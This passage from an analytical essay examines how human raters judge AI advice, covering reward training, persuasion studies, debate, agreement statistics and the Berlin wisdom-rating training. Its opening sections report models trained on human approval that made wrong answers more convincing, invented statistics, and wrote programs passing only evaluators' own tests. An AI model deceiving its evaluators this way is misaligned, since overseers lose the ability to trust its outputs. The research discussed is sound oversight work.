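Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, and treats the result as a typical effect of training on a flawed reward. In the first row of the table, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance.

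The problem came from the reward, not from a lack of effort by the evaluators. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after the training than on those written before it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

The training removed the signs by which people usually recognise a mistake. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and the programs passed all of these while failing others.

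The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages can't be carried over to current chatbots. The results also don't show that the right answers were beyond human recognition, only that evaluators had trouble recognizing them in three minutes. Other people had established those answers by reading the passages without a time limit. But the evaluators at least had a passage to check against. A person rating advice to Joyce has nothing like that for the hardest part of the question, so if the study had tested advice, the researchers would have seen only that approval went up.

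Later work has looked at how such errors get past people. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced only by checking, a laborious step that training on preferences leaves out. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines claims that a model made up while learning to persuade, in cases such as a murder trial from 1804. The researchers asked the model about these claims outside the persuasive setting to see whether it could recognise them as unsupported. They conclude that some were deception and others were hallucinations, which the model didn't recognise as false. A rater who asks a chatbot to check its own advice in a fresh conversation may therefore catch some made-up claims but can't rely on catching them all.

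### Being persuaded and recognising a better answer

Someone who changes their mind and feels that they have learned something may have finally seen the point of good advice, or may have fallen for a bad argument. The feeling helps a rater tell these apart only if it is more common after good arguments than after bad ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. In most of its experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the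 AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A rater who thinks "I had never looked at it that way" after reading an answer should therefore not take that as a sign that the answer is wise.

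The experiment did not test whether people can recognise the better of two arguments. The researchers assigned each persuader a position to argue, and a listener who changed their mind about a policy wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Listeners also met one persuader at a time, with no opponent to point out false claims.

### Explanation, debate and delay

Researchers can try to help raters recognize advice wiser than their own by explaining what to look for. Kruger and Dunning tried this kind of explanation in their last experiment, with logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The weakest quarter of the students solved an average of 0.3 out of ten puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then read a short explanation of how to solve such puzzles. Afterwards, the weakest students who had read it correctly judged whether their own answers were right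 or wrong on an average of 9.3 out of ten puzzles, compared with 3.5 for the weakest students who had not. Those who had read it also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0.

Yet in the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, every answer came with an explanation, and once the language model had been trained, its explanations made people worse at judging. The difference is that Kruger and Dunning taught a method that students could apply to any answer, whereas each of the model's explanations supported one answer. Kruger and Dunning also knew that their method was correct. They didn't test whether students would have accepted an equally confident explanation of a wrong method, and the weakest students might well have accepted it. Explanations of advice should therefore come from someone other than the adviser and should give raters something to check, such as whether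 the person advised could still reverse her decision.

In a debate, people hear an opponent's objections as well as an explanation. Dunning notes in the OpenMind interview that courts already work this way, since the opposing lawyer will tell you how you are wrong. In his Academy talk, he mentions current experiments in which people are as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, but a second person who looks at the answers spots the mistakes. A second person doesn't help when the mistake is part of conventional wisdom, because they believe it too.

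*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a passage that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw no debate. In the terms of the ceiling model, style should matter less in such a debate because two copies of the same model write equally well, and each has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

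But the debaters could quote the passage, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In a debate about Joyce, judges would have nothing like that to check once the question became how much her independence is worth. Debate would still help with the points that can be checked. A critic of Answer A would soon mention that hiring a manager is possible, and the rater could then consider that option. Wen and colleagues warn that few studies have tested aids like debate on subtle errors that mislead people, which are the errors that matter most here.

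The easiest remedy is to have people rate the advice later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Ratings given months later would therefore reflect much less of the persuader's influence. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and someone who has drifted back to their old opinion may have lost a better one. It would be more promising to have raters reread the answer after a week and list what they now object to. Their first impression would have time to fade, and they would still have the reasons in front of them, though we can't tell from a decline over several months whether a week would be enough.

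Researchers who want to use AI for AI safety research face a similar problem. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to evaluate, because people have to judge arguments without an experiment to settle them. He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. For advice, the second approach would mean testing a chatbot on what people can check, such as its facts, its consistency and the options it finds, and then partly trusting its judgment on the rest. People come to trust a good doctor or an old friend this way. It is riskier with a system trained on ratings, because the system may have become careful only where raters could catch its mistakes, like the programs that passed every test their evaluators thought of and failed the others.

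## What disagreement between raters shows

On most panels that rate advice, the raters disagree to some extent. A researcher needs to know how much the raters disagree and why before looking for better ones or deciding that wisdom is only a matter of taste.

### How researchers measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict. Suppose two people compare 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 65 of them. If both had picked by coin toss, they would have matched in about 50.

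Cohen's kappa corrects for such matches:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree 65% of the time and each chooses the first answer about half the time, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Weighted kappa, which suits numerical scores, counts near misses as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance with any number of raters.

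Readers need both the agreement rate and kappa, because kappa can be very low when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how far experts agreed about individual points in peer reviews of scientific papers. For points made by human reviewers, pairs of experts agreed 84.7 per cent of the time on whether the point was correct, but kappa was only 0.12. Those figures imply that the experts would have agreed about 83 per cent of the time by chance, as they would if each called nine points in ten correct. They agreed less often about how significant a point was (60.2 per cent), but kappa was higher, at 0.34.

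The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between raters who score on a scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The overall ICC for a single rater was 0.27, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

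An ICC depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how consistently the raters score them. About 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores came from differences between the replies, which gives an ICC of about 0.27. If the researchers had added some very bad replies and quadrupled that variation, the ICC would have risen to about 0.60, or 108 ÷ (108 + 73), even if the psychiatrists had rated no more consistently.

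### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose one rater gives Answer A, which advises Joyce to keep her business and pay for child care, 6 points out of 7, and another gives it 2. There are at least four possible causes:

1. Carelessness. The second rater skimmed A and missed the suggestion of a two-week visit.
2. An unclear criterion. The first rater scored how practical A is, and the second scored how kind it is.
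3. Different knowledge. The second rater is a lawyer and knows that Joyce may be unable to stop paying a nanny at once.
4. Different values or conceptions of wisdom. The second rater thinks that grandchildren come before a business, or that advice without compassion can't be wise.

Researchers can detect carelessness by asking people to rate the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had first called it slightly better.

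Raters' own inconsistency limits how much they can be expected to agree with each other. A rater who reports their settled preference correctly 80 per cent of the time will match their own earlier choice 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two such raters with identical preferences would also match each other only 68 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The two raters with a kappa of 0.30 might therefore have nearly the same preferences. Inconsistency isn't always a sign of carelessness, because people can also change their choice when two answers are almost equally good.

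If the ranking changes with the wording of the question, disagreement between raters is probably due to an unclear criterion. In Kumar and colleagues' second study, people in advice-giving jobs ranked four revised answers to each Reddit post. They tended to put a human comment revised by GPT-5 first when asked which answer was best overall, but a revised GPT-4o answer first when asked which would do the most good over the next few months. If the researchers had asked only for "the best advice", some participants might have answered the first question and others the second.

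To test whether raters disagree because they know different things, researchers can give both raters the missing fact and see whether their scores move closer together. This is harder when the missing facts are about the person seeking advice. One of the psychiatrists described having to picture the person who would receive each reply, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do." In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human raters agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40.0 per cent on prompts tailored to a particular user, whose preferences they may not have shared. The sample was very small, and the tailored prompts also led to longer answers, so the drop may have several causes.

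When people rate consistently, understand the question the same way, know the same facts and still disagree, the best explanation is that they have different values. A rater's scores should then differ from the others' in the same direction on many answers, and the rater should be able to give a reason.

The idea that disagreement has causes worth studying is fairly recent in AI development. Developers usually took a majority vote and treated the minority's votes as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) challenged this practice with two large collections of human preferences between AI answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39 per cent of the pairs in one collection and 24 per cent in the other, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 and 0.39, respectively.

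The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. Length was a likely factor in 38 per cent of the sampled pairs from the first collection and 44 per cent from the second. Vague requests were a likely factor in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in 14 and 24 per cent. For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

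Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible for disagreements about length and format. But they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers classified new examples separately, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A preference for short answers is a matter of taste and needn't involve different values or ideas of wisdom.

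### Why three psychiatrists disagreed

Jafari and colleagues interviewed their raters after the scoring. The raters were three psychiatrists, called A, B and C in the study, who had all attended a 90-minute session on how to use the scales. They agreed least on "boundaries", a factor that covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.09. A's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 and C's averaged 2.1. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

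C gave nearly every reply the same score. That can be a sign of carelessness, but C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues call this a disagreement about values that further training could not remove. They are probably right that A and C hold different views of what an AI owes its users. But the criterion was also unclear, since it evidently allowed both readings. If A and C had been asked to score only whether the reply said it came from an AI, they could have given the same score while disagreeing about whether such a reminder matters. The rubric's writers would then have to settle the dispute about values.

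Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means agreement was worse than chance. A difference in strictness explains this better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The ICC was slightly above zero, so the scores must on average have risen and fallen together a little. If psychiatrist C had always scored two points below psychiatrist A, for example, they would never have given the same score but would have ranked every reply in the same order.

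The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about suicidal thoughts (their scores were an average of 0.60 points from the panel's mean) than over replies about attention deficit disorder (0.46 points). The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

### Conceptions of wisdom

Ordinary people also have different ideas of what wisdom is. In *Laypeople's conceptions of wisdom and its development*, Glück and Bluck (2011) analysed questionnaires in which 1,955 readers of the German magazine GEO rated how important eight characteristics are to wisdom. They used a statistical method to sort the readers into two groups with similar patterns of answers. The 37.9 per cent with a "cognitive" conception emphasised knowledge, experience of life and complex thinking. The other 62.1 per cent,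 who had an "integrative" conception, also considered these central but rated empathy and concern for others as markedly more important than the first group did.

Two of these readers chosen at random would have a 47 per cent chance of holding different conceptions of wisdom. If they rated Answers A and B, a reader with an integrative conception might mark A down for its lack of warmth, even if both readers thought equally well of its reasoning.

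Age made a larger difference than sex. Sixty-eight per cent of readers aged 11 to 20 held the cognitive conception, as did 51 per cent of those in their twenties, but only 35 per cent of older readers. It was held by 41 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. A panel of students could therefore reach a different average from a panel of their parents, even if both rated carefully. But most of the readers had university degrees and were probably interested in popular science, so the percentages may not apply to other groups.

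Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied how people judge wisdom. Participants imagined ten people, including themselves, a scientist, a teacher and a 12-year-old, facing a difficult choice with no clear answer. They compared these people in pairs on 19 characteristics and then rated how wise each one was.

The same two dimensions emerged in all eight cultural regions. One was reflective orientation, which includes thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and drawing on experience. The other was socio-emotional awareness, which includes caring about others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with wisdom ratings (0.47, compared with 0.23). When people seemed equally reflective, participants often rated those who seemed more caring as slightly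 less wise, except among the highly reflective. Participants gave their highest wisdom ratings to people who seemed high on both.

Participants from different regions agreed closely about how reflective the ten people were (an average correlation of 0.97 between regions), but less about how socially and emotionally aware they were (0.81). An international panel might therefore agree more on whether advice to Joyce is well reasoned than on whether it is caring. This is only a guess, because the participants judged descriptions of people rather than advice, and the convenience samples may not represent their countries.

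Most of the German readers said that empathy was central to wisdom, while Rudnev and colleagues' participants gave it little credit unless a person also seemed reflective. The two groups differ in many ways, but people may also rate by standards other than those they state. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found signs of this among nine experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adjusted a language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the expert's account of their criteria to information about their background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. This is weak evidence, because the model was small and predicted poorly in any case, but it is still a reason to check what raters say in interviews against their scores.

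### Agreement about AI answers

Recent studies of AI answers report agreement between raters ranging from almost none to almost perfect. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) had experts rank artificial counselling dialogues. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine annotators score 300 generated responses.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether AI advice contains practical help as well as comfort. Two outside raters, recruited online, applied the test to 191 answers by ignoring every sentence that only offered support and judging whether the rest was still a complete reply.

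| Study | What people judged | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental-health replies | ICC, single rater | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 (56% agreement) |
| *Graph2Counsel* | Counselling dialogues, on most qualities | Krippendorff's alpha | About 0.70 |
| Ariel and Laban | Whether comfort had replaced practical help | Weighted kappa | 0.79 |
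| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Generated responses | Average correlation between pairs of raters | 0.97 |

The statistics are not interchangeable. For instance, differences in strictness between raters lower the psychiatrists' ICC but don't affect a correlation. The studies also differ in their raters, instructions and range of answers.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The psychiatrists agreed more about whether a reply showed active listening (an ICC of 0.30) than about its boundaries. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators agreed most on whether an answer was complete and least on whether it kept to its proper scope. A single score for wisdom combines many such qualities, and each rater decides how much each one counts, so low agreement on it would not be surprising.

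### What averaging can and cannot repair

Low agreement between individuals does not show that there is nothing to measure. If raters' errors are independent, they partly cancel out in an average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when a single rater has reliability *r*:

> reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4 and five raters, the formula gives 2 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77. For the three psychiatrists, whose single-rater ICC is 0.27, it gives an ICC of 0.53 for their average rating, the same figure Jafari and colleagues report.

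Persuasiveness may be a case of this kind. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, pairs of people agreed only 56 per cent of the time, but a language model's choices matched the majority vote 72 per cent of the time, which would be unlikely if people had voted at random. The shared pattern in their votes may have come from a superficial feature of the arguments, though.

The formula is too optimistic when raters make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two raters' errors, then averaging *k* raters leaves this fraction of one rater's error variance:

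> *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *k*

If raters' errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), averaging ten raters reduces the error variance to 0.10 of one rater's. If the errors correlate at 0.6, for example because most raters like a comforting tone, ten raters reduce it only to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, and a thousand reduce it only to about 0.60.

Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Suppose that half the variation in each rater's scores comes from real differences in wisdom and half from errors unrelated to wisdom. If the errors correlate at 0.6 between raters, any two raters' scores will correlate at 0.8, because shared errors count as agreement. For the average score of ten raters, the Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.98, which is considered excellent. Yet only 61 per cent of the variation in that average comes from wisdom. Agreement statistics can't reveal this because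 they compare raters only with one another.

High agreement may also mean that the raters were measuring something narrower than wisdom. Ariel and Laban warn that two people who write a rubric together agree "almost by construction", so they place more weight on their outside raters. The outside raters' agreement shows that other people can apply the test, but not that the test measures wisdom, and Ariel and Laban don't claim that it ranks answers by overall quality. Answer A would do well on the test because it contains hardly any comfort to remove. It would do just as well if Joyce had spent her last money on the business and hadn't said so. Researchers can also raise agreement by training raters to follow one set of rules, whether or not the rules are good.

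Even a clear preference for one kind of advice may be weak evidence of what the advice achieves. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated the quality of AI advice at 3.72 on average and human advice at 2.63. Neither kind changed what people did in a task with incentives, and people who received advice were not significantly more confident in their decisions than people who received none.

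### Averages and distributions

An average of 4 for Answer A can mean that all ten raters gave it a 4, or that five gave it a 2 and five a 6. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because the result may not match any expert's judgment. They regard averaging as a policy choice because it commits a developer to a compromise that nobody has defended.

One remedy is to report the spread of scores as well. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) measures spread as the average gap between pairs of raters. For Answer A, that gap would be 0 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The study avoids agreement statistics because it treats preferences as subjective, with no single correct answer.

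A chatbot's training can also take the spread of ratings into account. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one answer about as strongly when annotators are split as when they agree, even when the models learn from every individual vote. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and these models were better at telling disputed pairs of answers from undisputed ones.

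The full distribution of ratings includes careless ratings along with considered ones, and it describes only the people on the panel. With three psychiatrists, it is just a list of three opinions. Averaging is better when disagreement comes from random slips. When raters stand by their scores after being asked again and give different reasons for them, researchers should report the separate views and how many raters held each.

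Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, so that readers can see which approach led to which scores. They would also send the most disputed replies for human review. For Answer A, the report might say that five raters gave it a 2 because they assumed the children had just lost their mother and five gave it a 6 because they assumed a divorce, and Joyce knows which assumption is correct.

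## Training raters with scoring rubrics

Researchers can reduce disagreement between raters by training them before they score. The Berlin group described its training in enough detail for others to repeat it and to see how it might affect the ratings.

### The Berlin training step by step

Staudinger and colleagues usually found raters through newspaper advertisements. They looked for people who often give advice and have experience evaluating texts. Scientists working on a study can also rate answers if they don't know who gave which answer or what the hypotheses are.

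The whole panel first spends about five hours on general training, in which the trainer warns them about four errors:

1. Leniency. Some people avoid harsh criticism and score everything too high.
2. Avoiding extremes. Some people never give a 1 or a 7, for fear of being wrong.
3. Shifting standards. After a very good or very bad text, raters may score the next one too low or too high.
4. Self-comparison. Raters compare the speaker's values with their own and see more similarity than there is. The manual's example is a cat lover who takes a passing remark as proof that the speaker loves cats too.

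The raters then practise using the 7-point scale by scoring seven vehicles, including a bicycle, a sports car and a semi-trailer, on how well each would carry heavy cargo over a long distance. The trainer teaches the raters to compare each vehicle with an ideal, such as a train or a ship, rather than rank the vehicles from best to worst, which is tempting because the scale has as many points as there are vehicles.

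Raters next read four fairy tales of different lengths and score each one separately for quality and for how many fantastic elements it contains. In one tale, a prince disguises himself as a pedlar to teach a proud princess humility, so the story has a moral but no magic. In another, a farmer's oxen grow horns too big for the gate and he climbs a tree to heaven, but the story has little point. The exercise shows raters that a text can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and that a short text can be better than a long one.

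The trainer then divides the panel into groups of at least two and randomly assigns each group one of the five Berlin criteria. Raters don't learn what the other criteria are until all scoring is finished. This guards against the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. A rater who has to give a low score to an answer they think is good can write a comment, and the trainer assures them that the other criteria will capture the answer's strengths.

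Each group discusses Joyce's problem and works out an ideal answer for its criterion. The trainer introduces as many themes as possible, including options the problem doesn't mention. For example, the children could play in a room next to Joyce's shop, or Joyce could take a month or two off or place a marriage advertisement for her son in the newspaper. The raters agree on what an answer needs to earn a 7, a 4 or a 1.

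Finally, the raters score three practice answers, which the project team wrote to represent low, middle and high performance on every criterion. The training ends when they agree with the team's scores and can explain them. If there are many answers to score, the trainer may calibrate the raters again halfway through. Training for all five criteria takes six to seven days, and raters need further training before they score a different type of problem.

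Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, used this procedure with ten raters, who spent about six hours on their own criterion. Each rater then scored 375 answers from 125 people in the Berlin area, for about $1,400. Their reliability coefficients averaged .71 and ranged from .57 to .89.

In *How to measure wisdom*, ten students with the same training reached correlations between .47 (life context) and .72 (procedural knowledge). Glück and colleagues note that earlier studies found higher agreement and suggest that middle-aged academics may make better raters than students. But these figures don't show that the students agreed less than the raters in the 1997 study, because the two studies used different statistics. The 1997 coefficients are Cronbach's alphas, which describe the combined scores of several raters. Two raters whose scores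 correlate at .55, for example, have an alpha of .71.

### Agreement with the authors

The main objection to this training is that it teaches raters the Berlin group's theory of wisdom. The criteria come from that theory, the group wrote the practice answers, and raters complete the training by agreeing with the group's scores. The training includes no step in which a rater could show that the group had scored an answer wrongly. Trained raters may therefore agree with each other partly because they have all learned to agree with the group.

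In the high-scoring practice answer, the speaker wonders whether Joyce caused the breakdown of her son's marriage, and infers that the son is probably less to blame, since he has the children. Nothing in the problem supports either idea. An ordinary reader might find the answer rambling and unfair to Joyce, though it asks many good questions. A rater who thought it unwise would have to raise their score to finish the training, whether or not they changed their mind.

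The practice answers may also undermine the fairy-tale lesson that length doesn't matter. In the English version of the manual, the low-scoring answer has about 500 words, the middle one about 640 and the high-scoring one about 1,050, so raters see only examples in which longer answers score higher. Adding a short answer that deserves a 7 and a long one that deserves a 1 would correct this. Anyone adapting the training for chatbots would need new examples anyway, because the Berlin answers are transcripts of people thinking aloud.

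Another weakness is that the procedure for scoring factual knowledge includes no check on whether the speaker's claims are true. Raters are instructed to judge this criterion mainly by whether the speaker seems to have thought deeply about life. A 7 requires broad knowledge and at least two relevant themes discussed in depth. An answer with detailed but false claims about small businesses could therefore score well.

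No rater judges the whole answer either. In the 1997 study, the researchers averaged the scores for all five criteria and three problems into one figure. The Berlin group calls an answer wise only if it scores high on every criterion, but an average can be high even when one score is low. An answer with four 7s and a 1 averages 5.8, while an answer with five 5s averages only 5. Such cases are probably rare, because scores on the five criteria tend to rise and fall together.

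Ratings from raters trained this way can still be useful. The raters help to construct the ideal answer, and because they don't know the hypotheses, they can't deliberately help to confirm them. Any skilled rating also needs a standard. Driving examiners learn to agree with the authority that wrote the test, and their verdicts still have value. A Berlin score does too, as long as researchers report it as a Berlin score, but a company that reported it simply as "wisdom" would be claiming more than the training can support.

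### Ardelt's critique and the Berlin reply

The sociologist Monika Ardelt rejected the theory itself in 2004. The Berlin group defines wisdom as expert knowledge about life, but Ardelt argued that wisdom cannot exist apart from individual people. She pointed out that an intelligent person may give a very wise answer about a fictitious problem and act much less wisely when facing a similar one in their own life. In her own theory, wisdom combines a person's cognitive, reflective and affective qualities, and the affective ones include compassion.

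Paul Baltes and Ute Kunzmann replied for the Berlin group in the same year. They distinguished wisdom as a body of knowledge from the wisdom of individual people, who at best come close to it. Staudinger and colleagues had already set a similar limit in the manual, where they aimed to measure what people know about life in general, not how they apply that knowledge to their own lives.

The reply is convincing when applied to rating advice. Joyce needs a good answer, and it matters little to her whether the adviser would follow it. If Ardelt is right about what "wisdom" means, a score for a chatbot's answer doesn't measure wisdom, but researchers could call it "quality of advice" and continue as before.

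Her emphasis on compassion is harder to set aside, because it affects which answers get high scores. The Berlin criteria reward an answer for considering other people's interests but not for being kind, so Answer B's warmth, for example, would not raise its score. In *How to measure wisdom*, Berlin scores had no correlation with self-reported empathy (−0.01), whereas scores on three wisdom questionnaires, including Ardelt's, correlated with it at between 0.26 and 0.39. Part of this difference may arise because the questionnaires and the empathy scale are all self-reports. But most of the German magazine readers surveyed by Glück and Bluck considered empathy central to wisdom, so raters who follow the Berlin training ignore something that many people look for.

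### The correlation with lay ratings

In earlier studies cited by Staudinger and colleagues in their 1997 paper, scores from raters trained on the Berlin criteria correlated .79 with lay people's wisdom ratings of the same answers. This is the best evidence against the charge that the criteria describe an idea of wisdom peculiar to the Berlin researchers, because lay raters would then probably not have ranked the answers so similarly. The correlation is also closer to the maximum than it looks, since neither set of ratings is perfectly reliable. If the reliabilities were .9 and .8, for example, the highest possible correlation would be about .85, the square root of .9 × .8.

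However, both groups judged the same transcripts, so anything in the text that impressed both of them would raise the correlation. Length is an obvious candidate. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with length, the correlation among answers of equal length is:

> (*r* − *ab*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If both sets of ratings correlated with length at .6, controlling for length would lower the .79 to .67. If they both correlated with length at .8, the result would be .42. The Berlin procedure includes counting the words in every answer, so researchers who have both sets of ratings can do this calculation. Vocabulary is a less likely explanation, since it correlated with Berlin scores at only .13 in *How to measure wisdom*.

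Like an ICC, the correlation depends on how much the answers differ. If the trained scores had varied half as much and the relationship had otherwise stayed the same, the correlation would have been about .54. Developers often need to compare two chatbots that both give competent answers, and .79 is probably too optimistic for that comparison.

Glück and colleagues compared ratings of different texts from the same people. Participants answered a Berlin problem and also described a difficult event and a serious conflict in their own lives. A separate panel of 28 students rated these interviews for wisdom, from 0 to 3. The Berlin scores correlated with the ratings at only .20 for the difficult event and .22 for the conflict. People tend to reason less wisely about their own problems, which may explain part of the gap. But these results suggest that the .79 mostly reflects agreement about a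 text and is weak evidence of how wise its author is. Researchers who rate advice need agreement about texts, but they still have to find out which features of the text led raters to agree.

When the correlation is high, untrained people put the answers in much the same order as trained raters. One good reason to spend a week on training anyway is that trained scores are easier to act on. A developer who learns that an answer got a 2 for handling uncertainty knows what to improve, but couldn't work that out from an overall wisdom rating of 3.

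### The same answers on Chinese criteria

If training makes raters' scores reflect a particular theory of wisdom, raters trained in a different theory should score the same answers differently. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* tested this with answers from 30 Chinese undergraduates, who spoke to a camera as if it were a friend. In one problem, the friend dreams of becoming a singer but is no longer young and sings very badly.

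The researchers had already asked 100 Chinese people to name wise individuals and define wisdom. They derived five criteria from the replies: cognitive engagement, practical engagement, social engagement, spiritual detachment from worldly matters, and a positive mindset, which means facing hardship with effort and contentment. Ten graduate students scored the videos on the Berlin criteria, and ten others scored them on the Chinese criteria, with two raters for each criterion.

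The two overall scores correlated at .73. With only 30 speakers, the true figure could plausibly be from about .50 to .86, but the two theories clearly overlap. The researchers then dropped positive mindset from the Chinese score because it tended to correlate negatively with the other criteria, and the correlation rose to .87.

The .73 is the fairer figure, because removing positive mindset made the two theories look more alike by leaving out part of what made them different. Chinese participants had included a positive mindset in their idea of wisdom, and it was the criterion that differed most from the Berlin theory. It correlated negatively with attention to life context (−.47) and value relativism (−.40). Among the Chinese criteria, its only statistically significant correlation was with practical engagement (.54). A speaker who urges the friend to keep striving for his dream may therefore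 seem wise by the Chinese criteria but naive by the Berlin ones.

Even the .73 may overstate how closely the theories agree. All 20 students came from the same psychology department and trained with the Berlin manual's methods. The videos also ranged from 14 seconds to over eight minutes, so both panels may have rated speakers higher just for saying more.

The panels did much worse on a second problem, adapted from a Berlin one, in which a teacher feels that life is meaningless because he never achieved a dream. Raters agreed so poorly on most of the Berlin and Chinese criteria that the researchers calculated no wisdom scores. They suggest that undergraduates have no experience of advising a teacher, and that doing so may even seem improper in China. The training may also have contributed, because the raters had practised on a video about studying abroad for a doctorate, whereas the Berlin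 manual recommends working out an ideal answer to each type of problem. If raters need to do this for every type of problem, the full Berlin training is impractical for chatbots, whose users ask about almost anything.

The students also disagreed about spiritual detachment, so the researchers replaced them with a 35-year-old professor and a 33-year-old editor, who agreed well (alpha of .83). The researchers conclude that raters need some life experience to understand this criterion. They may be right, but replacing raters until two agree is a risky way to establish reliability, because two people can agree when they share a misunderstanding.

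### Rubrics for AI answers

*MoReBench* handles unfamiliar cases by giving each scenario its own list of criteria. Berlin raters apply five broad criteria to any problem, so they must learn what handling uncertainty well means in Joyce's case. A *MoReBench* judge only has to decide whether the reasoning includes a particular point, which takes much less training.

The philosophers' criteria cover which moral considerations the reasoning identifies, how it weighs them, and whether it leads to advice someone could act on. The rubric below applies the same method to Joyce, with criteria weighted from −3 to +3. It is invented and far shorter than a real one.

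| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why the son is on his own with the children | +3 | No | No |
| Recommends a course of action | +2 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a risk of moving in with the son | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests that Joyce talk to her son | +1 | No | Yes |
| Assumes that Joyce can afford to pay for child care | −2 | Yes | No |

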